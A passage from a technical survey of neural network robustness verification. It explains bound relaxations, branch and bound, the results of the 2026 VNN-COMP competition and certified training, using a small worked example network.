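Marabou and NeuralSAT avoid many splits by using a relaxation to calculate bounds for the whole network. A relaxation is a simpler set of constraints that allows everything the network can do and possibly some things it can't. The verifier computes the highest score a rival class could reach under these constraints, which is much easier than finding the true maximum.

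If the loose constraints rule out a violation, the exact ones do too, so the network has the property. If they allow a violation, the network may still have the property, because the violation may be one of the impossible cases that the relaxation let in. The verifier can run the network on the suspicious input to check whether the violation is real. If the network classifies that input correctly, the property is still neither proved nor disproved.

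The small network from the section on encodings shows how much the choice of relaxation matters. It always gives A a score of 2.5 and gives B a score of h1 + h2, where h1 and h2 are the outputs of ReLUs that receive z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Both x1 and x2 lie between −ε and ε, and ε is 1 unless stated otherwise.

### Intervals

The simplest relaxation records only a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. Abstract interpretation does the same for the variables of a program, but a feed-forward network has no loops, so widening is unnecessary. Albarghouthi describes the approach as running the network on an infinite set of inputs instead of a single one.

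It is convenient to store each range as a center c and a radius r. For a layer that computes z = Wx + b, the new ranges are

```
new center = W·c + b
new radius = |W|·r
```

where |W| is the table of weights without its minus signs. A ReLU then turns the range from l to u into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

In the small network, both inputs have center 0 and radius 1. Then z1 and z2 have center 0 and radius 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and B's score is at most 4. This bound is more than 2.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

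The true maximum is 2. h1 reaches 2 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, and h2 is then 0. h2 reaches 2 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is −1, and h1 is then 0. The interval calculation adds the two maximums because it doesn't track that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs.

The error can grow quickly with depth, even without ReLUs. Suppose each layer replaces two numbers by their sum and their difference. Two such layers turn x1 and x2 into 2·x1 and 2·x2, so the true ranges double, but the calculated ranges quadruple because interval arithmetic doubles their width at each layer. After twenty layers, the calculated ranges are 1,024 times too wide.

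The advantage of intervals is speed. Computing them takes about as much work as running the network twice, so they are fast enough to use during training, as a later section explains.

### The triangle relaxation

A verifier can preserve the dependencies between neurons by bounding each neuron with a linear expression instead of a number. Weighted sums and stable ReLUs are already linear, so only unstable ReLUs need an approximation.

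If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of h = max(0, z) runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle with those three corners. Convex means that the straight line between any two points of the region stays inside it. Three inequalities describe the triangle:

```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)
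```

The last constraint bounds h above by the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). With l = −2 and u = 2, it becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1.

Linear programming leads to the same triangle. The mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU contained the inequalities h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l·(1 − a), where a had to be 0 or 1. If a can take any value in between, the first inequality requires a ≥ h/u and the second requires a ≤ 1 + (h − z)/l. A suitable a exists only if

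h/u ≤ 1 + (h − z)/l

and this rearranges to the upper line of the triangle. Replacing every ReLU by its triangle therefore gives the same linear program that a mixed-integer solver starts with, which limited B's score to 3 in the small network.

Solving linear programs is slow for large networks. The verifier needs bounds l and u for every neuron before it can construct the triangles, and finding each bound can take a separate linear program.

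### Working backwards from the output

CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods from 2018 and 2019, avoid the linear programs. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced DeepPoly as a form of abstract interpretation. It stores two numbers and two linear expressions for each neuron. The numbers are its lowest and highest values, and the expressions bound it in terms of the previous layer. As *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) explains, a verifier can trace these expressions back to the first layer. To find an upper limit on a score, it takes these steps:

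1. Write the score as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output h by a line in z. If h has a positive weight, use its upper line, and if it has a negative weight, use a lower line.
3. Replace each z by its weighted sum of the layer before. This step is exact.
4. Repeat until only the inputs are left, then set each input to whichever end of its range gives the highest result.

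For the small network, this takes one line:

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The terms in x2 cancel, which could not happen with intervals because x2 had already been replaced by a range. The calculation is also a proof of the kind Farkas' lemma describes, since it adds inequalities with non-negative multipliers. The multipliers come directly from the weights and the lines, so the method does not have to search for them.

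In a deeper network, the lines for each layer depend on that layer's l and u. The verifier therefore repeats the procedure for every layer, starting with the one closest to the inputs.

All the bounds on B's score in the small network grow in proportion to ε, so it is easy to find the largest radius at which each method can prove that A wins:

| Method | Upper limit on B's score at ε = 1 | Proves robustness for |
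|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | ε below 0.625 |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | ε below 0.833 |
| Exact | 2 | ε below 1.25 |

At a radius of 1, for example, the network is robust, but neither relaxation can prove it.

Linear bounds do settle the example from the first section in which a verifier bounded two scores separately and could not rule out a tie. There A's score was x1 − x2, and B's was an unstable ReLU with z = x1 + x2 − 1, which ranged from −0.1 to 0.3. The ReLU's upper line is 0.75·(z + 0.1), so A's lead over B is at least

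(x1 − x2) − 0.75·(x1 + x2 − 0.9) = 0.25·x1 − 1.75·x2 + 0.675

With x1 between 0.7 and 0.9 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.4, this is at least 0.15. The true minimum is 0.2, so the bound is slightly loose but sufficient for a proof.

Singh and colleagues found that DeepPoly was more precise than earlier methods and still worked on large networks. They also produced the first proofs of robustness to complex changes to an image, such as rotation, by dividing the possible changes into smaller groups.

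### Zonotopes

Boxes and DeepPoly's pairs of lines are both abstract domains, meaning ways to describe a set of possible values. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), the accuracy of this kind of analysis depends heavily on the domain. Another common choice is the zonotope, which *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses in an attempt to verify language models. A zonotope is the set of all points

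c + G·e

where c is the center, G is a table of numbers and each entry of e, called a noise symbol, can take any value from −1 to 1. The box around the small network's input is a zonotope with x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. Weighted sums keep track of the symbols exactly, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2.

Every zonotope is symmetric around its center, so a triangle can't be one. For an unstable ReLU, the verifier instead uses the space between two parallel lines: the upper line of the triangle and a line through the origin with the same slope. A new noise symbol represents the position between them:

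```
h1 = z1/2 + 1/2 + e3/2
h2 = z2/2 + 1/2 + e4/2
h1 + h2 = e1 + 1 + (e3 + e4)/2
```

B's score therefore lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is unchanged because the upper line is the same. The lower limit is worse than the interval limit of 0 because the parallel line allows h to be negative.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how constrained zonotopes correct this. They add the inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z for each unstable neuron, which cuts the parallelogram back to the triangle. The bounds become tighter, but they again require a linear programming solver. CLAD, which Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen released in 2026, is also a constrained abstract domain.

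### Optimizing the lower lines

The upper line of the triangle is the best possible single upper line, but the lower line can vary. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains that h ≥ α·z is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. A common rule, which *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses, sets α to 0 if the negative part of z's range is larger than the positive part, and to 1 otherwise. This keeps the area between the two lines small, but the choice of α doesn't depend on the property the verifier is trying to prove.

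The bound on B's score in the small network uses only upper lines, so the slopes make no difference there. To see their effect, suppose that A's score were x1 − 0.5 instead of 2.5, and that the task were to prove that B always wins. With slopes α1 and α2, B's lead is at least

```
α1·(x1 + x2) + α2·(x1 − x2) − x1 + 0.5
  = (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2 + 0.5
```

If each slope is either 0 or 1, all four combinations give a lower bound of −0.5 on B's lead, so the proof fails. If both slopes are 1/2, x1 and x2 cancel out and the lower bound is 0.5, which is the true minimum.

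α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. It calculates how the bound would change if each slope changed slightly, moves all the slopes in the direction that improves the bound, and repeats. If both slopes start at 1, moving them to 0.8 raises the bound from −0.5 to −0.1, and further steps toward 1/2 raise it to 0.5. Since every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, the verifier can stop at any point and use the current bound.

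Developers train neural networks in much the same way, so α-CROWN can use the same software and graphics processors. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier α,β-CROWN optimizes the bounds on the hidden layers together with those on the output. This helps because tighter bounds on a hidden layer shrink its neurons' triangles. On a graphics processor, the verifier can bound tens of thousands of input regions at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

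Tighter bounds can matter more than speed. *Fit-LRP* (2026) finds the best possible final linear bound by solving linear programs on a CPU, and has no GPU version yet. Combined with existing methods for tightening the bounds on earlier layers, it could beat leading GPU methods on some of the hardest control-system problems, because its better bounds left far fewer cases to check.

### The convex relaxation barrier

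Better slopes can tighten the bounds only up to a limit. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains a ReLU's behavior between l and u, so no other convex constraint on that neuron's z and h can improve on it. Hadi Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, give it as the reason methods that relax one neuron at a time may not produce bounds tight enough for a proof.

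For B's score in the small network, the barrier is at 3. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both z1 and z2 are 1, and the triangles allow h1 and h2 to be 1.5 each, although their real values are 1. The bounds of −2 and 2 on z1 and z2 are already exact, so they can't be tightened.

However, the barrier applies only to constraints that treat each neuron separately. It does not rule out better bounds from linear constraints that involve several neurons, or from dividing the input region.

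### Constraints on several neurons

Adding the upper lines for h1 and h2 gave h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2. If we consider the two neurons together, we can prove something stronger:

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1

The right side equals x1 + 1. Depending on which neurons are active, the left side is 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 0. None of these can exceed x1 + 1 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so the inequality always holds. Since x1 + 1 is at most 2, the inequality gives the exact answer.

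The improvement comes from ruling out z1 and z2 both being close to 2, which separate triangles can't do. But finding such an inequality is hard in a large network, because there are an enormous number of possible groups of neurons.

Shmuel and Katz reduce the computation needed by creating joint constraints for only a few neurons. They choose these neurons with rules that verifiers already use to decide which neuron to split on. Those rules identify neurons whose relaxation is too loose, which are also the neurons that a joint constraint is most likely to help. Shmuel and Katz prove that the resulting bounds are never looser than the original bounds.

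In tests of local robustness for handwritten digits, Marabou with the method added solved 49% more queries than standard Marabou and took 17% less time. The networks were all fully connected, so the results don't show how well the method works for the convolutional networks that most image benchmarks use.

Another way to get past the barrier is to add cutting planes, which mixed-integer solvers have long used. A cutting plane is an inequality that holds for everything the network can do but rules out some impossible solutions that the relaxation allows. The joint inequality above is an example, since it rules out h1 = h2 = 1.5. Cutting planes can also include the 0/1 variables from the mixed-integer encoding, so they can restrict which neurons are active together.

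The verifier α,β-CROWN has two methods for adding cutting planes, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, which Ladner and colleagues list among its core techniques. Each cutting plane is an extra inequality that makes the bound take longer to calculate, so it is worth adding only if it saves more time elsewhere.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A ReLU can also be written exactly with a product:

```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h·(h − z) = 0
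```

The last line means that h is either 0 or z. A semidefinite relaxation replaces every product of two variables, such as h1·x2 or x2², with a new variable, which makes the constraints linear. To limit the values the new variables can take, the relaxation arranges them in a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, a condition that every matrix of actual products meets. Some matrices that do not come from actual products also meet it, so this is still a relaxation.

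For the small network, the basic version limits B's score to 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This is less than 2.5, so it proves robustness at ε = 1, where the triangles failed, and up to a radius of about 1.036. The bound is not exact because the basic version allows x2 to be 0 while x2² is 1, which is impossible.

The drawback is the size of the table, which has an entry for every pair of variables. With 10,000 neurons, that is about 100 million entries.

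Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, argues that existing linear and semidefinite relaxations are still so loose that their guarantees are too conservative. A stronger formulation, called a completely positive program, is exact but NP-hard to solve. As a compromise, Rosen uses a semidefinite relaxation that also requires the entries of its matrix to be non-negative. Standard solvers can't handle this version at a practical scale, so the method represents the large matrix as a product of smaller ones.

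With that shortcut, the search may stop at a solution that is only the best in its neighborhood. The true limit on B's score could then be higher than the reported one, so using the result as a bound would be unsound. Rosen's main contribution is a way to search for a certificate that the solution is the best overall. In the experiments, the bounds were consistently tighter than those of the standard semidefinite method and often matched the exact answer.

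### Shrinking the input region

A verifier can also tighten ordinary linear bounds by using the condition that defines the violation it is searching for. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints to remove parts of the input region, then tightens the bounds on the hidden layers.

In the small network, a violation requires B to score at least 2.5, and the linear relaxation showed that B's score is at most x1 + 2. Any violation must therefore have x1 ≥ 0.5, so the verifier can ignore the rest of the box.

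With x1 between 0.5 and 1, z1 and z2 range from −0.5 to 2 instead of from −2 to 2. The upper line for each ReLU becomes h ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4, and adding the two gives

h1 + h2 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

This is below 2.5, so the rest of the box contains no violation either, and the network is robust at ε = 1. The proof needed no joint constraints, semidefinite program or splits. On this network, repeating the step proves robustness at every radius below 1.25, which is the exact limit.

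The small network is an unusually easy case because the bound depends on only one input. In an image classifier, the bound may depend on hundreds of pixels. If one pixel takes a value that makes a violation less likely, the others can often offset this, so a single inequality may narrow each pixel's range only slightly.

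## Branch and bound, and the results of the 2026 verifier competition

When a relaxation is too loose to prove a property, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. The bounds are usually tighter because each case adds constraints on the inputs or the neurons. SMT solvers use the same method for integers.

### The algorithm

The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole input region. It then repeats these steps:

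1. Take a case from the list and calculate an upper limit on the rival class's score.
2. If the limit rules out a violation, close the case.
3. Otherwise, look for a counterexample. If there is one, the property is false and the search ends.
4. If the search finds no counterexample, split the case in two and add both halves to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds.

Many verifiers look for counterexamples with projected gradient descent. The method starts from a point in the region, moves it a little in the direction that most increases the rival class's score relative to the correct class's, pulls it back if it leaves the region, and repeats. In the small network from the last section, A always scores 2.5 and B scores h1 + h2. At the point (0.5, 0.2), both neurons are active and B scores 2·x1, so the search raises x1. If ε is 1.3, x1 can reach 1.3, where B scores 2.6,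 more than A.

A split usually fixes one unstable neuron as active in one half and inactive in the other. After enough splits, every neuron's state is fixed within a case and the network is linear there, so a linear program can find the rival's exact highest score. Either that score is too low for a violation, or the input that produces it is a real counterexample. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, apart from rounding errors. In 2018 Rudy Bunel and colleagues pointed out that Reluplex, Planet and the mixed-integer methods were all forms of branch and bound that differed in how they calculated bounds and chose splits.

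### The small network in three cases

At ε = 1, the linear relaxation limits B's score to 3, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it starts with the first neuron, whose input is x1 + x2:

- If the neuron is inactive, h1 is 0. B's score is then at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which can't exceed 2. The verifier closes this case.
- If the neuron is active, h1 is x1 + x2. B's score is at most 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which can still be 3. This case stays open.

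The verifier splits the open case on the second neuron. If that neuron is active, B scores 2·x1, and if it is inactive, B scores x1 + x2. Neither score can exceed 2, so both cases close and the network is robust.

The proof needed three closed cases, one fewer than the four combinations listed in the section on encodings. The reduction can be much larger in a real network. With 60 unstable neurons, if a case closes after ten splits, the verifier does not have to check the 2⁵⁰ combinations inside it.

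### Using the split constraints

A split replaces a neuron's ReLU with a straight line and limits the inputs to those that put the neuron in the chosen state. CROWN, which works backwards from the output, uses the straight line but not the limit on the inputs. Its last step takes the worst point in the whole input box, even if the split excludes that point.

As a result, a proof can fail even after the verifier has split every neuron. The last section considered a version of the small network in which A's score is x1 − 0.5 and the task is to prove that B always wins. If both neurons are inactive, B scores 0 and its lead is 0.5 − x1. Over the whole box, the lowest value of this lead is −0.5, at x1 = 1. But no point with x1 = 1 belongs to this case, because neither neuron's input is negative there and the two inputs can't both be 0. The negative value is therefore a false alarm, and the verifier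 can't remove it by splitting because it has already split both neurons.

β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, solves this by adding each split constraint to the bound with a non-negative multiplier β. In this case x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both zero or negative, so adding multiples of them can only lower the result:

0.5 − x1 ≥ 0.5 − x1 + β1·(x1 + x2) + β2·(x1 − x2)

If both multipliers are 1/2, x1 and x2 cancel, which gives an exact lower bound of 0.5 on B's lead. The multipliers work as in Farkas' lemma, but the verifier searches for them by gradient ascent, together with the slopes α. Any non-negative multipliers give a sound bound, and here raising both from 0 to 0.3 already proves a lead of at least 0.1.

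With this method, the verifier doesn't need to solve a linear program for each case, and a graphics processor can handle many cases at once. The developers of α,β-CROWN call the combination of branch and bound with β-CROWN the most important part of their tool, in a description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

### Choosing what to split

A poor split produces two cases, each about as hard as the original. The simplest rule is to choose the neuron with the loosest relaxation, but that neuron may have little effect on the output. Better rules also account for the neuron's effect on the score, or compare the bounds from several trial splits. Trying every split would be slow because a network may have thousands of unstable neurons.

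In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues use linear bounds as a shortcut for choosing which neuron to split. Their method, GenBaB, also applies to curved functions such as the sigmoid, where a split divides the range of the neuron's input. Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid never becomes exactly linear, however often the verifier splits it.

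### Splitting the input box

The verifier can also cut the input box into smaller boxes. In the small network at ε = 1, suppose it cuts the range of x1 in half. For negative x1, B's score is at most 1.33, which is low enough to prove that half. For positive x1, the limit is 2.67, which is too high. Cutting this half again, at x1 = 0.5, gives limits of 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof. If the verifier had started by halving the range of x2, both halves would have had a limit of 2.67 and neither would have been proved.

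This proof also took three cases, but input splitting needs more when the property only just holds. At ε = 1.2, B's highest score is 2.4, barely below A's 2.5. Splitting neurons still takes three cases, while repeatedly halving the range of x1 takes six. If a ReLU changes state inside a box, its relaxation has some error, and the box must be small enough that this error doesn't close the remaining gap between the scores.

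The number of inputs matters even more. As with Marabou's parallel search, input splitting works best with few inputs, even if the network is large. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA, a verifier based on zonotopes, splits both at the same time.

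### Reusing what earlier cases revealed

When a verifier closes a case, it has proved that no violation has that combination of neuron states. NeuralSAT records these results as learned clauses. BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turns them into cutting planes.

For example, suppose the verifier has ruled out every case in which neuron 3 is active and neuron 8 is inactive. In the 0/1 variables of the mixed-integer encoding, this is the inequality a₃ ≤ a₈. Adding it to the relaxation can tighten the bounds in other cases, including ones where the verifier has split neither neuron. The earlier method GCP-CROWN got its cutting planes from a general mixed-integer solver, which was too slow for large networks.

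A verifier can also keep this information for later queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* does so across a series of related queries about one network. For instance, finding the largest radius at which a network is robust may involve testing many radii around the same input. A combination of neuron states that is impossible in a large box is also impossible in every smaller box inside it.

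*Clip-and-Verify* applies clipping, its method of shrinking the input region, to each case. This can greatly reduce the number of cases, but it doesn't always save time. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a page that collects published results, lists 40 proofs about the stability of a controller. For these, the most thorough version of clipping reduced the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time only from 115 to 84 seconds.

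On another benchmark, with 194 queries about networks used in databases and video streaming, the thorough version halved the number of cases but took 47 minutes instead of 26, according to Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP*. A lighter version left slightly more cases but took only 19 minutes, so checking more cases less thoroughly can be faster.

### The rules of VNN-COMP 2026

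VNN-COMP compares verifiers on the same networks and properties. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and two tracks. The regular track contained the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, with 3,373 queries in total. The other six benchmarks, with 245 queries in total, formed the extended track.

The organizers ran every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 verifiers ran on a machine with a graphics processor. Each query had its own time limit, usually between 20 seconds and a few minutes, and faster answers earned no extra points.

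A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. Nobody knew the right answer to most queries in advance, so if two verifiers disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply a valid counterexample.

The organizers then scaled the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark got 100, so a benchmark with 12 queries counted as much as one with 1,080. The highest possible total in the regular track was 2,400.

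### The results

These are the results of the top four verifiers in the regular track, along with SuperSimple, a deliberately simple verifier that came ninth:

| Verifier | Score | Queries solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 |
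| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, with the maximum score of 600, and Vibecheck was again second, with 574.

The penalty affected the ranking. On one benchmark, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers, but the organizers rejected 86 others, which reduced its score there to zero. If it had returned "unknown" for those 86, it would have finished just ahead of PyRAT. On another benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of 60 queries but answered the other one incorrectly, so it lost to Vibecheck, which solved 53.

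α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen and colleagues report. The regular track then had 16 benchmarks instead of 24, so the total scores for the two years aren't comparable.

### Vibecheck

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software people create by telling a language model what they want instead of writing the code themselves.

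It combines most of the methods from the last few sections, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and optimized slopes for the ReLU relaxation. It also has a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors, which its developers say may be new. It matched or beat α,β-CROWN on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks, although researchers had been developing α,β-CROWN and its underlying methods for years.

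Bak's group also entered nnenum, a verifier it first published before coding agents existed. nnenum solved 1,378 queries, less than half as many as Vibecheck, and the organizers rejected 58 of its answers. It solved fewer queries partly because it ran without a graphics processor and took part in only about half of the benchmarks.

Neural network verification suits coding agents well. The main methods are published, several verifiers are open source, and earlier competitions provide thousands of queries for testing. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. A false proof is harder to detect, because the organizers notice it only if another verifier finds a counterexample or they built the query with a known answer.

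The organizers rejected none of Vibecheck's answers in the regular track. This is good evidence that its code has few serious bugs, but it doesn't prove that the verifier is sound.

### How far simple methods go

Konstantin Kaulen built SuperSimple to measure how many of the queries are easy. It looks for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, without ever splitting the problem into subproblems.

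SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Most violations in these benchmarks are therefore easy to find, and the more elaborate methods matter mainly for proofs.

More than half of the queries that SuperSimple solved came from one benchmark, safeNLP, which supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 regular queries. In safeNLP, small networks with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs classify sentences. One of its two tasks is to recognize when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. On the other benchmarks, SuperSimple solved 32% of the queries, α,β-CROWN 91% and Vibecheck 88%.

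SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 queries on a benchmark of malware classifiers, so this benchmark can hardly separate good verifiers from mediocre ones. It proved nothing on three of the hardest image benchmarks, which was to be expected because their designers had removed the images that basic CROWN, or a similar method, could already verify. A simple verifier would do better on ordinary images than its competition results suggest.

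### What makes a query hard

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The table compares the winner with PyRAT, which came third, on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
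| Binarized traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

The lattice networks can be very large, but they have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region finely. Their properties also compare the output with a randomly chosen number, which is often far from the limit the verifier has to prove.

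The drone controller is tiny, but its properties cover whole regions of possible flight states instead of a small box around one state. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of these properties.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain softmax functions and products of variables, which are harder to bound than ReLUs. The two transformers in the competition are far smaller than those in normal use. Their designers reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard operation with an easier one. Even so, the best confirmed methods left many queries unresolved at a radius of 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale.

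No verifier proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. α,β-CROWN solved 36 queries, all of which had counterexamples. The outputs of the neurons in these networks jump between −1 and 1, so a small change in a neuron's input can have a large effect on the next layer.

The way a network is written can also affect how many queries a verifier solves. On Relusplitter, the benchmark that includes networks rewritten to have more unstable neurons, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 queries, while PyRAT solved 94. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) found that verifiers differ in which of these difficulties they handle badly. So a single ranking can't show which verifier is best for a particular network.

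### What the scores hide

The VGG-16 result is for a network with 138 million parameters that works on full-sized photographs, but in some of the 18 properties only one pixel can change. In others every pixel can change, but Ladner and colleagues give no radii, so it is unclear how large a change the proofs allow.

The MetaRoom benchmark is about recognizing objects from a moving camera. In the examples given, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimeter or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The best verifiers solved 99 of the 100 queries, but a real robot's camera would move much farther. Small changes are easier to verify because they leave most neurons stable.

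A verifier can earn points in the competition without a proof. SobolBox estimates the range of the outputs by sampling many inputs, and its developer states that its reports of "no counterexample" are unsound. It still earned points for 204 such reports, and full marks on two benchmarks, because its answers agreed with those of other verifiers.

One unexplained result changed the scores on the transformer benchmark. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 queries, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The designers had removed nearly all the queries for which an attack could find a counterexample, so the benchmark is a poor test of soundness. ACT's answers may be right, but the organizers rejected ten of its answers on other benchmarks. Because scores are scaled to the best result, ACT's 200 proofs reduced α,β-CROWN's score from 100 to 61.5.

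Verifier developers also design many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular ones. It didn't come first on all seven, but developers tend to choose problems they have been working on.

Teams can also tune their settings for each benchmark, and many benchmarks return from year to year. NNV's developers, for example, say they adapt its method to the benchmark. Someone with a new network would have to find suitable settings without earlier competitions to learn from. Kaulen built SuperSimple partly to show what a non-expert could achieve. NeuralSAT uses the same settings everywhere, so its 78% may be a better guide than the winner's 94% to how a verifier performs on an unfamiliar problem. The organizers aim to reduce tuning in future competitions.

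## Training networks so that their robustness can be proved

How much a verifier can prove depends heavily on the network's training. Many ordinary networks fail verification because they are not robust. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) tested networks from earlier papers, including plain ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Out of 2,500 queries about these ReLU networks at a radius of 0.012 (about 3/255), three verifiers running on graphics processors found counterexamples for 2,262 and proved robustness for only 102.

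Adversarial training makes networks more robust by attacking the training images at each step and training the network to classify the altered images correctly. The resulting networks resist attacks well, but verifiers can rarely prove that they are robust. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network this way. It classified 88.23% of the test images correctly, and 73.26% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at a radius of 2/255. But a branch-and-bound verifier, with up to ten minutes per image, could prove robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 images. The network may still be robust on most of the others.

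The proofs fail because adversarial training does not keep the verifier's bounds tight. Many neurons remain unstable, so branch and bound has too many cases to check.

### How training can make a proof easier

The small network from the earlier sections shows how training can help. Suppose that one of its weights, w, can change:

```
z1 = x1 + w·x2      h1 = max(0, z1)
z2 = x1 − w·x2      h2 = max(0, z2)
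score_A = 2.5       score_B = h1 + h2
```

At ε = 1, B's highest possible score is 2 for every w from 0 to 1, so A always wins. But the interval bound on B's score is 2 + 2w. In the original network, where w = 1, the bound is 4 and the proof fails. With w = 0.2, the bound is 2.4 and the proof succeeds.

Changing w here would not reduce the adversarial training loss, because B's score on the worst real input would stay the same. Certified training, which minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, would reduce w.

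The change makes the network easier to verify but can make it less accurate, because x2 has little effect on the output when w = 0.2. At the point (0, 3), the original network outputs B and the new one outputs A, which is an error if B is the right answer.

### Interval training and MTL-IBP

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss:

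loss = log(1 + Σ exp(rival's score − correct class's score))

The sum covers all the rival classes. For robustness, we want to minimize the highest loss anywhere in the box around each training image. Computing that exactly is as hard as verification, but we can bound it on both sides:

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ interval loss

The adversarial loss is the loss at the worst point an attack can find. The interval loss replaces each difference in scores with its upper bound from interval arithmetic. In the small network with w = 1, the adversarial loss is 0.47 and the interval loss is 1.70. Reducing w to 0.2 leaves the adversarial loss unchanged but lowers the interval loss to 0.64. With two classes, an interval loss below log 2, or about 0.69, is enough to prove robustness.

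Sven Gowal and colleagues introduced interval training, also called interval bound propagation or IBP. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give its loss as

κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · interval loss

Training starts with κ = 1 and a radius of 0. It then gradually lowers κ to 0 and raises the radius to its full value, which keeps the process stable.

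Networks trained this way are easy to verify but much less accurate. MTL-IBP, which *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) introduced, replaces the ordinary loss with the adversarial one:

(1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · interval loss

Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and 1 gives pure interval training. Useful values can be very small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) tested values from 0.0005 to 0.05 in a similar loss. As α fell, standard accuracy (the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly) rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply.

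The mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. This is harmless, because a sound verifier checks the network after training. SABR, another leading method, takes a similar shortcut by computing interval bounds only for a smaller box around an adversarial example.

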